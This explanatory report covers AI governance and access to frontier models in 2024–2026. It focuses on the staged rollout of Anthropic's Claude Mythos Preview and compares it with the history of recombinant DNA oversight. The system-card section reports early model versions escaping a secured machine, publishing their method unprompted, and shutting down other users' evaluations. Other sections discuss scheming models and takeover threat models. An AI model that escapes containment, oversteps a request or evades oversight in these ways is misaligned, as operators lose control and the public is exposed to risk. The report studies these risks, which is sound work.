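Many of the scientists who wanted looser rules also wanted to do the experiments, and NIH existed to promote research. Its director said in June 1980 that the agency must avoid the role of regulator. This conflict of interest was milder than the one inside the Atomic Energy Commission, and the Office of Technology Assessment suggested that another agency might be a better overseer. But the evidence supported relaxing the rules. By 1981, NIH knew of three violations, none of which had endangered anyone.

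### Responsible self-government, or a way to avoid a law

Fredrickson himself judged that "the beginnings were honorable". One commenter, in a remark preserved by the National Library of Medicine, called the guidelines "the model of a responsible approach to a dangerous technology" and wished that nuclear engineers had shown the same caution. The 2015 article *Pathogen Security* praises scientists for acting early and so avoiding restrictive legislation.

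Critics make the same point, but as a complaint. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's recollection that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Both sides agree that the scientists' initiative helped keep Congress out, but disagree about whether that was good.

The favorable verdict seems right about laboratory safety. The scientists raised the alarm about their own work, stopped some of it, and accepted rules that slowed them down. Their choice of what to discuss is harder to defend. Baltimore opened the Asilomar conference by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of human beings and military uses. The organizers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to talk about eugenics and who should control the direction of research, but did not. Few participants knew that Stanford had already applied for its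 patent.

A meeting of less than four days could plausibly agree on containment but could hardly have settled the ethics of altering human heredity. Later bodies also left the ethics aside. NIH confined itself to safety, and the Cambridge board declared the "philosophical issues" beyond its scope. In 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment found that the federal government had still not formally considered where the research might lead or whether it should happen. A presidential ethics commission took up the implications of human genetic engineering the following year.

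Governments had dealt with weapons separately, through the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that came into force a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). In June 1982 the NIH advisory committee decided not to add a ban on using recombinant DNA for biological weapons, because it considered the treaty broad enough. But the treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which had joined it, was then using genetic engineering in a large secret weapons program. Conditions on American research grants could not have applied to that program.

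## Machine learning: how companies came to have the strongest systems first

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program adjusts itself to fit examples, instead of following rules written by a programmer. Defense agencies paid for much of the early work. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, with money from the Office of Naval Research. (A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training changes the strength of the connections.) From 1963 ARPA, later renamed DARPA, supported AI groups at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University, and for some years let them choose most of their own problems.

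In 1969 Congress required defense research to have a direct connection to a military function. In 1983 DARPA began Strategic Computing, a ten-year machine intelligence program whose projects included a driverless vehicle and an assistant for fighter pilots. The program spent about $1 billion and fell well short of its goals. For a later DARPA project, the research institute SRI built software assistants. A start-up turned part of that work into Siri, and Apple bought the start-up in 2010.

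During these decades the Pentagon had little trouble finding out what AI could do, because it funded the leading groups, there were few of them, and they published most of their results.

### The move to companies after 2012

University researchers produced the result that drew companies into machine learning. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in ImageNet, a contest in which programs label photographs. The network's top five guesses missed the correct label 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Training had taken less than a week on two video-game graphics cards. Google bought the researchers' three-person company the following year. By 2017, when the Pentagon began Project Maven to apply commercial image recognition to drone video, technology was moving mainly from companies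 to the military, a pattern known as spin-on.

Larger networks trained on more data kept performing better, so money mattered more each year. OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it set up a profit-making arm because it did not expect donations to cover its computing costs, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Chief executive Sam Altman said in 2023 that training the GPT-4 model had cost more than $100 million. By August 2025 the cost of a frontier training run was approaching $1 billion, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025).

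*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, contrasts this history with that of nuclear energy, which companies entered only after the government had built the weapons. With AI, private firms have led while people were still discovering the technology's capabilities and risks. The contrast leaves out the decades of defense funding, but it fits the period in which AI became powerful enough to worry governments.

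Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, or 91.6 percent, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Universities produced one alone and five with companies. OpenAI made 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The dataset is hand-picked and not exhaustive, and it would miss a model that an intelligence agency had built in secret.

A secret state lead is possible in principle, but much less likely in AI than it was in cryptography. GCHQ hid its discovery of public-key cryptography for more than twenty years, but that work needed only a few mathematicians. A frontier model needs an enormous number of advanced chips, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of them.

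As companies took the lead, they published less. Stanford HAI found that 80 of the 95 models were released without their training code. For several of their largest models, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer disclose the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training), the amount of training data or how long training took.

### Company spending and the Pentagon's AI request

Five companies expected to spend up to $828 billion on data centers, chips and other capital projects in 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Amazon planned $220 billion, Google's parent Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, up to $88 billion. The total approached the roughly $1 trillion the United States was spending on defense that fiscal year. Capital spending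 by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon requested $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control in fiscal year 2027, including $46 billion for a "sovereign AI arsenal" that would take several years to build. DefenseScoop put the request for AI supercomputers and the infrastructure to power them at nearly $30 billion. The Pentagon also requested $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group, which had received $225.9 million the year before, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

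The AI and command request equals about 7 percent of what the five companies planned to spend. If it does not overlap with the request for autonomous warfare, the two total $113.1 billion, or about 14 percent of that planned spending.

Much of this money depended on Congress approving an unusual package. Only $1 billion of the autonomous warfare request was in the regular budget. The administration wanted another $350 billion for defense as one-time funding, and assigned $102.5 billion of that to next-generation technology and autonomy, according to the *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). Lackey (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that senior Republican appropriators had doubts about the package. Lackey's company sells AI planning software to the military and would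 benefit from more funding, as he acknowledges.

A later Senate bill moved nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion one-time request, about a fifth, into ordinary funding, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. That money also has to cover needs such as missile defense.

The companies' figure isn't directly comparable to the Pentagon's. Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses, and most of the new data centers will serve ordinary customers. The Pentagon can also use a commercial model without paying for its development. But the comparison suggests that the Pentagon has little influence as a customer. In 1962, it and NASA could shape integrated circuits because they bought nearly all of them. A new supercomputer would let the armed forces run models on their own machines, but they would probably still have to get the best models from companies.

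### The gap between internal and public models

Customers may wait months for a model that already exists inside a company. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. It announced a reasoning model called o3 on December 20, 2024 and released it on April 16, 2025, just under four months later.

In July 2025, OpenAI reported that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The company launched GPT-5 a few weeks later, but the olympiad model was still months from release, as AI Frontiers noted that August.

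In May 2026 another unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported that month. The conjecture was about the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946 and which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By then Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos, which was not available to the public.

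These cases show that a company can have a capability months before selling it. They are a poor guide to the average gap, because companies choose which internal results to announce. A model that wins a medal is more newsworthy than one that slightly improves on its predecessor and goes on sale three weeks later. Some large gaps may also go unreported, since a company may never mention a strong model it has.

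In the mathematical examples, an internal model may also do better partly because the company let it run much longer on one problem than a paying customer would. Some of the apparent gap would then come from a difference in spending. To calculate the average gap, researchers would need the dates when staff began using each model and when it was released, and a comparison of the internal and released versions under the same conditions. Companies do not routinely publish all of this, although some laws now require them to report on internal use.

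The value of a few months' lead depends on how fast AI is improving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counting length by how long a skilled person would take. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. A lead of $t$ months therefore multiplies it by

$$2^{t/3.6}$$

A lead of six weeks, or about 1.4 months, multiplies the length of tasks a model can complete by 1.3, and a lead of six months multiplies it by 3.2. If the best public model could complete ten-hour tasks, a model six weeks ahead could complete tasks of about 13 hours, and one six months ahead, about 32 hours.

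This calculation applies a trend across many companies' models to a single laboratory, whose progress comes in jumps. Just after a release, a laboratory may have nothing much better than what it sells. The calculation is more useful for comparing periods. In August 2025 AI Frontiers cited METR's earlier doubling time of about seven months, which would make a six-month lead equal to a factor of only 1.8. The doubling time is now shorter, so outsiders who wait the same number of months fall further behind.

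The essay *My picture of the present in AI* informally estimates that the best public models can complete tasks a little over one hour long with 80 percent success, and the best internal models tasks a little under two hours long. If that length doubles every 3.6 months, the internal models would be roughly two to three months ahead. But the internal figure is the writer's expectation, and the doubling time comes from a different success rate and set of tasks.

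### How soon rivals catch up

A leading company seldom stays far ahead of its competitors for long. Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into a single measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In spring 2026, the best released models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of one another on this index, with overlapping margins of error.

Open-weight models trail the leading models by some months. Their makers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run them without the maker's permission. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model must score higher than the model it is catching up with.

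| Comparison | Period | Lag behind the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, general capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Chinese models, general capability | 2023 to about the end of 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight models, cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The Chinese figure is Epoch AI's comparison with American models, which have led the index throughout. The longest gap, 14 months, ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the table doesn't show that Chinese developers are three months behind the makers of open-weight models. The averages differ partly because they cover different periods and use different rules for when one model has matched another. The cyber figure is from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which collects its research on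 the subject.

The true gap is probably longer than four months. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, perhaps because their makers tune them more heavily to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones. Epoch also cannot score models that laboratories have not released. Its table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, from May 2026, as unreleased and gives it no score.

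Followers can also catch up using far less computation. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, though it labels the figure speculative. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, scored within one point of Grok 4 that December with about $4.2 \times 10^{24}$, less than a hundredth as many. The comparison exaggerates the general pattern, because other American models did better than Grok 4 with less computation. Even so, very high spending seems to give a company an early lead more reliably than a lasting one.

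All these lags are measured from the day the leading model goes on sale. If a laboratory uses a model for two months before release, and open-weight models match it four months after release, the laboratory has had the capability for six months before anyone can run an equivalent independently. Theft could end that lead much sooner. RAND, a research institute, has defined five levels of security for AI laboratories, the highest meant to stop the most capable attackers in the world. Google said the security of its Gemini 2.5 model was in line with the second-lowest level.

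### Reasons to keep a model inside

A company has less commercial reason to release a model once the model can do AI research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI testing group Apollo Research, notes that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers at AI companies. A company that automates their work can build its next model faster, and use that one to build the next faster still. If it sells the same model, its rivals can speed up too. The company therefore has a reason to cut back on outside sales, and might keep some systems internal for as long as it uses them.

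Acharya and Delaney make a similar argument in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, asking why a company would give competitors the tools that speed up its own research. They point out that Google engineers already had an internal coding assistant trained on the company's own data. AI was writing over a quarter of Google's new code in 2025. That shows heavy internal use, but Google was also selling its strongest general models then.

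METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that an AI model can harm people outside a company before the company releases it. Thieves might steal the model, employees might misuse it, or it might pursue goals that its makers did not intend. The usual test before release makes sense for a car or a toy, where the main danger is to the customer, but METR wanted AI companies to test for dangerous capabilities before staff used a model widely.

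Stix and colleagues concentrate on two dangers. A company might unknowingly let a scheming model, one that covertly pursues its own goals, help build its successors. A few people might also gain enough power from a secret advance to disrupt democratic government. Their report recommends an internal oversight board, limits on which staff can use a model and for what, and confidential disclosure to government agencies. It addresses these proposals to the companies, so the board would have access and perhaps competence but little independence.

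The April 2025 report had to rely largely on company forecasts, and by its own account outsiders knew very little about internal use. Its economic argument is sound if AI speeds up research as much as the companies expect. It has less detail on how soon faster research would be worth more than the income from sales.

### The pull of revenue and competition

So far the companies have mostly kept selling. According to Epoch AI's table, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026, GPT-5.4 in March and GPT-5.5 in April, four to eight weeks apart. If OpenAI had stopped, its customers could have moved to Anthropic or Google.

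Companies also have to earn back what they spend on data centers. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that four of the five companies behind the $828 billion in planned spending, all but Microsoft, had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, meaning they spent more on capital projects than their operations brought in. Keeping its best product off the market is expensive for a company that is borrowing to build data centers.

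A company might also sell a model while blocking the use it most wants to keep from rivals. Anthropic has begun to add safeguards against using its models for frontier AI research. If such safeguards work, companies will have less reason to withhold whole models, but outsiders will get a less capable version than the company's own staff use. Outsiders could test the public version thoroughly and still learn little about how useful the internal version is for AI research.

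Selling a model also gives customers some influence over its safety. The think tank CNAS expects businesses and governments to be more cautious than consumers, and so to demand safer products. A company that uses a model only internally has no such customers. CNAS wants companies to tell the government about severe risks from internal use.

### The case against delaying release

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay from the AI Futures Project, argues that withholding a seemingly dangerous model from the public until it passes tests can make matters worse if the company keeps using it internally. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario about the rapid automation of AI research.

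The essay's main concern is an AI that takes over, either for its own goals or on behalf of a few people. On this view, the crucial moment comes when a company lets a model automate the research that produces its successors, because a model with bad goals could pass them on. A safety test when the successor is ready for release would come too late, since by then it might be able to hide the problem, outmaneuver those who want to stop it, or escape.

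Delaying release would leave everyone else with weaker models. Outside researchers could not study the newest systems or use them for safety work, and the public would have less warning of how fast they were improving. In *AI 2027*, only the leading company and a few senior officials see the acceleration as it happens, which contributes to the failure to respond.

The most obvious objection is that some customers might use a powerful model to attack computer networks or develop a biological weapon. The essay accepts that delaying release reduces this risk in the short term, but considers the risk of global catastrophe from models at the level of Claude Mythos quite low. It adds that gradual release helps society prepare, while a long delay could end in a sudden jump in capabilities.

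A delay of a few months still clearly helps against serious harms that fall well short of a global catastrophe. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. If open-weight models trail by six to seven months in these skills, a company can give a new model to defenders first, and they can fix many flaws before attackers have anything similar. Acharya and Delaney call this period an "adaptation buffer".

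According to the essay, perhaps the biggest drawback of public release is that it would speed up competitors' AI research. Rivals could use the model directly or train their own on its outputs, which would shorten the leader's advantage and might leave less time for safety work. The author guesses that the benefits of release outweigh this drawback, but is "far from confident" that policies which delay release do more harm than good. A delay might also lead to limits on internal use, which the author accepts would change the balance.

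The argument is strongest against rules that apply only at release, since a company can obey them while already using its most capable model to develop the next one. It is less convincing as a reason to release every model quickly, because outside researchers and officials could learn much from an unreleased model if they had proper access to it. The essay argues that limited access misses most of the benefits, because wide use reveals abilities that a few testers would overlook and makes more people aware of them.

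The essay suggests that companies should release models that can nearly or fully automate AI research before using them for that research. A company that did this alone would give its rivals its best research tool before its own staff had benefited from it, so few are likely to try it unless a law or agreement also binds their competitors.

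## Claude Mythos Preview: who saw it, and in what order

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model was exceptionally good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic never put it on general sale and instead chose which other organizations could use it. Anthropic's documents and press reports show roughly when each organization got access.

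### One day of checks

Anthropic had let employees use earlier models as soon as tests during training suggested they were ready. The jump in ability with Claude Mythos Preview worried the company, because employees run its models in coding tools that can act on company computers. It kept the model out of those tools for 24 hours while staff looked for signs of misalignment, meaning unintended goals or behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes this review.

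A team ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They tested the model on a replayed week of employees' real coding requests and checked whether it was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities. They also tried to get it to steal its own weights (the trained parameters), and it refused. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and research leaders let internal use go ahead.

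The most worrying behavior appeared only after internal use had begun. In one exercise, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a secured computer and message the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. When a researcher asked another early version to stop one evaluation, it shut down similar evaluations for every user. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions. It acknowledges that it did not know how much risk those versions posed when it first deployed them.

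Anthropic's explanation is that rare failures show up only over many long sessions, that a small group of testers cannot supply much variety, and that a one-day deadline drew attention to the most blatant problems. The account is candid, and the company plans to repeat the exercise with later models. But Anthropic's own staff designed the checks, ran them and made the decision, and nobody outside the company could ask for a second day.

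### The leak and the announcement

The public learned about the model by accident. Anthropic's publishing software made uploaded files public unless someone changed a setting, which left close to 3,000 unpublished files publicly searchable. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they included a draft announcement describing Mythos as far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities. Nolan told the company on March 26, and it closed public access to the files. It also confirmed that a small group of "early access customers" was already testing the model. Those customers got access within 30 days of Anthropic's staff, before the public knew the model existed.

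Anthropic briefed senior officials across the US government on the model's capabilities before any external release, according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. If "external release" includes early access for customers, the officials heard about the model before March 26. If it means only the formal launch, some customers may have been using the model before the government knew what it could do.

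Anthropic formally launched the model on April 7, exactly six weeks after internal use began. It was the first time the company had published a system card for a model without making it generally available. The card gave the public a lot of information, including accounts of embarrassing incidents, but most readers had no way to check any of it.

Anthropic also said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, had not required it to hold the model back. The company could therefore have sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April without breaking that policy.

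### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave limited access to the model through a program called Project Glasswing. Its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partners: seven large technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom), the nonprofit Linux Foundation, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access, but Anthropic did not name them. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

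Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. To let defenders work without interruption, automated monitors looked for misuse but did not block anything, which made the choice of partners the main safeguard.

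Anthropic made that choice, but the White House soon wanted to influence it. In late April, an unnamed official told *The Wall Street Journal* that the administration opposed a plan to expand access from roughly 50 organizations to 120, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. The official cited the risk of misuse and a worry that Anthropic lacked enough computing power to serve more users without slowing the government's own access.

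On June 2, after several weeks of working with the government and others, the company went ahead with a larger expansion, to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it looked for organizations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included organizations in power, water, healthcare and communications, sectors that Anthropic acknowledged were not well represented in the first group.

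In October Anthropic replaced this arrangement with three levels of access that security professionals could apply for. By then it had newer models to offer.

### Access among American agencies

The system card says that government organizations tested the model before its release, but it does not name them. In April the press reported that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, was testing it. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reports, citing two sources, that the National Security Agency was also using it, although the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military uses. One of the sources said the model was also in wider use within the department.

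It was not clear at first what the NSA was doing with the model. By May 1, the agency was reportedly using it to look for flaws in Microsoft software (Curry, 2026, *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*). The NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it has two reasons to want to find such flaws. Its interest in using the model makes it a poor choice as the only government body to judge whether the model is safe to release.

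The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the agency with the most obvious defensive need, had to wait for access. It defends civilian federal networks and advises companies that run banks, power plants and other essential services. Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model, but Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* reported in April that the agency could not use it. The Treasury Department was still negotiating for access.

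It is unclear why CISA was late. The agency had lost more than a third of its workforce, and the administration wanted to cut as much as $707 million from its next budget. Many officials also avoided the subject because of the government's legal fight with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026). Other civilian agencies complained that the White House cyber office had told them nothing. In early May Anthropic itself briefed the agencies' chief information officers, a job that would normally fall to the government.

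CISA got full access around June 10, nine weeks after the public announcement. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) adds that the White House had still not given the agency clear instructions for using the model. The Next Web reported that a small group in a private online forum gained unauthorized access on the day of the announcement, well before the country's civilian cyber defenders had full access.

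### Access in Britain and the EU

Britain's AI Security Institute published its own test results on April 13, but it had probably received the model before the April 7 launch. Anthropic says an unnamed outside tester ran an early version through two simulated networks, and that it completed the corporate one but not the industrial one. The institute reported the same pattern on two similar simulations.

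The rest of Europe had much less access. That month, officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies spoke to *Politico*, and only Germany's agency said it was in talks with Anthropic. Even the German agency had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. By May 11, the European Commission had met with the company four or five times and still had no access.

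One explanation is competence. The British institute had £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, and had tested at least 16 models, while the Commission's AI Office had struggled to hire. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) quotes Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, who suggested that Anthropic wanted the best testers with the least risk of leaks and called the AI Office "an unknown quantity". Washington's opposition to wider access may also have mattered.

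But competence can't be the only explanation, because OpenAI agreed in May to share its cyber model with the same AI Office. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had it within about a week.

By September 10, ENISA was also testing Anthropic's Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had agreed to the testing in principle in June, and the EU's powers over such models had become enforceable in August. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that the Commission did not say whether pressure had led to the testing. Anthropic had a newer version by then, Mythos 5.1, and neither side would say which configuration ENISA had.

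Each lead time in the table starts from February 24, when Anthropic's staff began using the model. Most are upper limits, because the press or the organization itself reported the access after it had started.

| Who | What they could do | When | Days after Anthropic's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-access customers | Test the model | By March 26 | 30 at most |
| Named Glasswing partners | Use it for security work | By April 7 | 42 at most |
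| UK AI Security Institute | Test it and publish results | By April 13 | 48 at most |
| CAISI | Test it, according to press reports | April | 65 at most |
| NSA | Use it | April | 65 at most |
| About 150 more organizations | Use it for security work | From June 2 | 98 or more |
| CISA | Use it | About June 10 | About 106 |
| ENISA | Test the successor, Mythos 5 | By September 10 | 198 at most |

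Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. In June it widely released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, but a US export-control order soon led it to disable both. The order also cut off the British institute in the middle of an evaluation, according to Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*.

### What the British institute found

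The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, called capture the flag, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text. The institute sorts these tasks by difficulty and averages several runs of each. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

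Capture-the-flag tasks test skills one at a time, but a real intruder has to combine many, so the institute had built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take people about 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At the prices Anthropic later set for its partners, that many tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on the mix of input and output.

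Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole simulation, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It did not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. The institute cautions that this is weak evidence of how well the model can attack such equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network leading to the equipment.

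Ten attempts, with three successes, is a small sample. If the attempts were independent, a 95 percent interval for the true success rate runs from about 11 to 60 percent. The average number of steps is probably a better guide to the gap between the models. Results were still improving near the token limit, so an attacker with more money or patience might do better.

The simulated networks had no one defending them and lacked some common security software, and the tests did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it was inside, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

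A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The change from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. Anthropic was still improving the model when the institute tested it in April, so an overseer who had tested it only once would have had results that were out of date within weeks.

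### Who got to patch first

The case for limited access is that a general release would have given attackers the model on the same day as everyone else. The developer Simon Willison wrote on launch day that the restriction "sounds necessary to me". A Bloomberg editorial called the staged release a public-spirited process. By early June the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity.

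People outside Glasswing also benefited, because when Microsoft or the maintainers of Linux repair a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. Anthropic also argued that finding flaws was no longer the slow part, since people still had to verify them, report them and write the repairs. If so, doubling the number of organizations searching in April might have lengthened the queue of flaws waiting to be handled without producing many more patches.

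But updates from large software companies do not protect everything. Banks and utilities also run their own code, often on old equipment that is hard to update, and they configure networks in ways that create new weaknesses. Only partners could use Mythos to inspect these systems. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named partners. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, told Schaefer in an interview that European banks were among the most alarmed by the model.

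The value of early access depends on how soon attackers get something similar. If that takes six to seven months, as Epoch AI estimates for open-weight models, the first partners had about that long to prepare, starting April 7. The organizations that Anthropic admitted on June 2 had four to five months, and ENISA had only one or two. These figures apply a general estimate to one model, and Anthropic itself forecast in June that many other companies would need another six to twelve months. Even so, organizations with earlier access had much more time to prepare.

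On April 23, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, which was less capable than Mythos at finding flaws, and offered it to thousands of vetted defenders. This spreads protection more evenly but gives each defender a weaker tool. It also makes vetting harder, because a company can't get to know thousands of partners as well as it can fifty.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told *Politico* that he was deeply concerned to see companies, not regulators, deciding how to handle such risks. Neither arrangement resolves that concern. Some of Anthropic's reasons for its list were good, but a government it left out had no way to appeal, and the first list gave more protection to large American technology companies than to the water systems everyone depends on. A public agency might have drawn up a similar list, but it would probably have had to explain to a legislature why the country's cyber defense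 agency was not on it.

### Was the danger exaggerated?

Some people suspected that Anthropic withheld the model partly to advertise it. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play", although he thought the people panicking about its implications were right. Anthropic was considering offers that valued it at more than $900 billion, so it had a strong financial interest in being known for having the most powerful model.

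Anthropic also had practical reasons to start small. The leaked draft described the model as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release, and the White House doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power for more partners. The company might have limited access for a while even if it had seen no danger.

Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, offered some evidence for the skeptics by showing that eight much smaller models could detect a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a striking discovery. This corrects the idea that only Mythos could recognize such a flaw, but the task was easier than the original one because Fort already knew there was a flaw to find, and Mythos had also worked out, without human help, how to exploit it.

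In June more than 100 security experts and executives asked the government to lift the export order, writing that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Their request gave them a reason to play down the difference between Mythos and other models. Politicians, by contrast, sometimes overstated the models' abilities. Senator Mark Warner said at a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*, an unnamed official later said that the model had identified some weaknesses within hours in tests, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time.

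The British results fall between the two extremes. The institute, a public body with no commercial stake, found that Mythos Preview was clearly better than the best earlier models, but all the leading models were improving quickly at cyber tasks. In February the institute had estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. By May both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Anthropic was right that the danger was real, but it was soon not the only company with such a model.

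Outsiders can also check some of Anthropic's discoveries directly. For many unfixed flaws, the company published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a written description of the flaw. The hash does not reveal the description, but once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the company had written it by April. Security experts still have to judge how serious each flaw was. IBM had no comparable way to prove what it knew about the DES tables while keeping the details secret.

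## The US government as early viewer: the orders and tests of 2026

Before June 2026, the US government relied on voluntary agreements to examine AI models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in August 2024 with the testing body now called CAISI, promising it access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and left out other frontier developers.

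In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements too. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had hoped to beat China by innovating quickly and without guardrails. By then CAISI counted more than 40 completed evaluations. An outsider cannot tell from that number alone how long the testers had with each model, or whether any company changed a model because of what they found. CAISI had no power to demand access to a model or to hold back its release.

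### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The White House decided that it needed something more formal because of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. President Trump was due to sign an executive order in May but publicly rejected it a few hours before the ceremony, saying that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. That draft would have given the government 90 days with a new model, while the version he signed on June 2 allows up to 30. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI who had reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the change "a game changer" because laboratories could now take part without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

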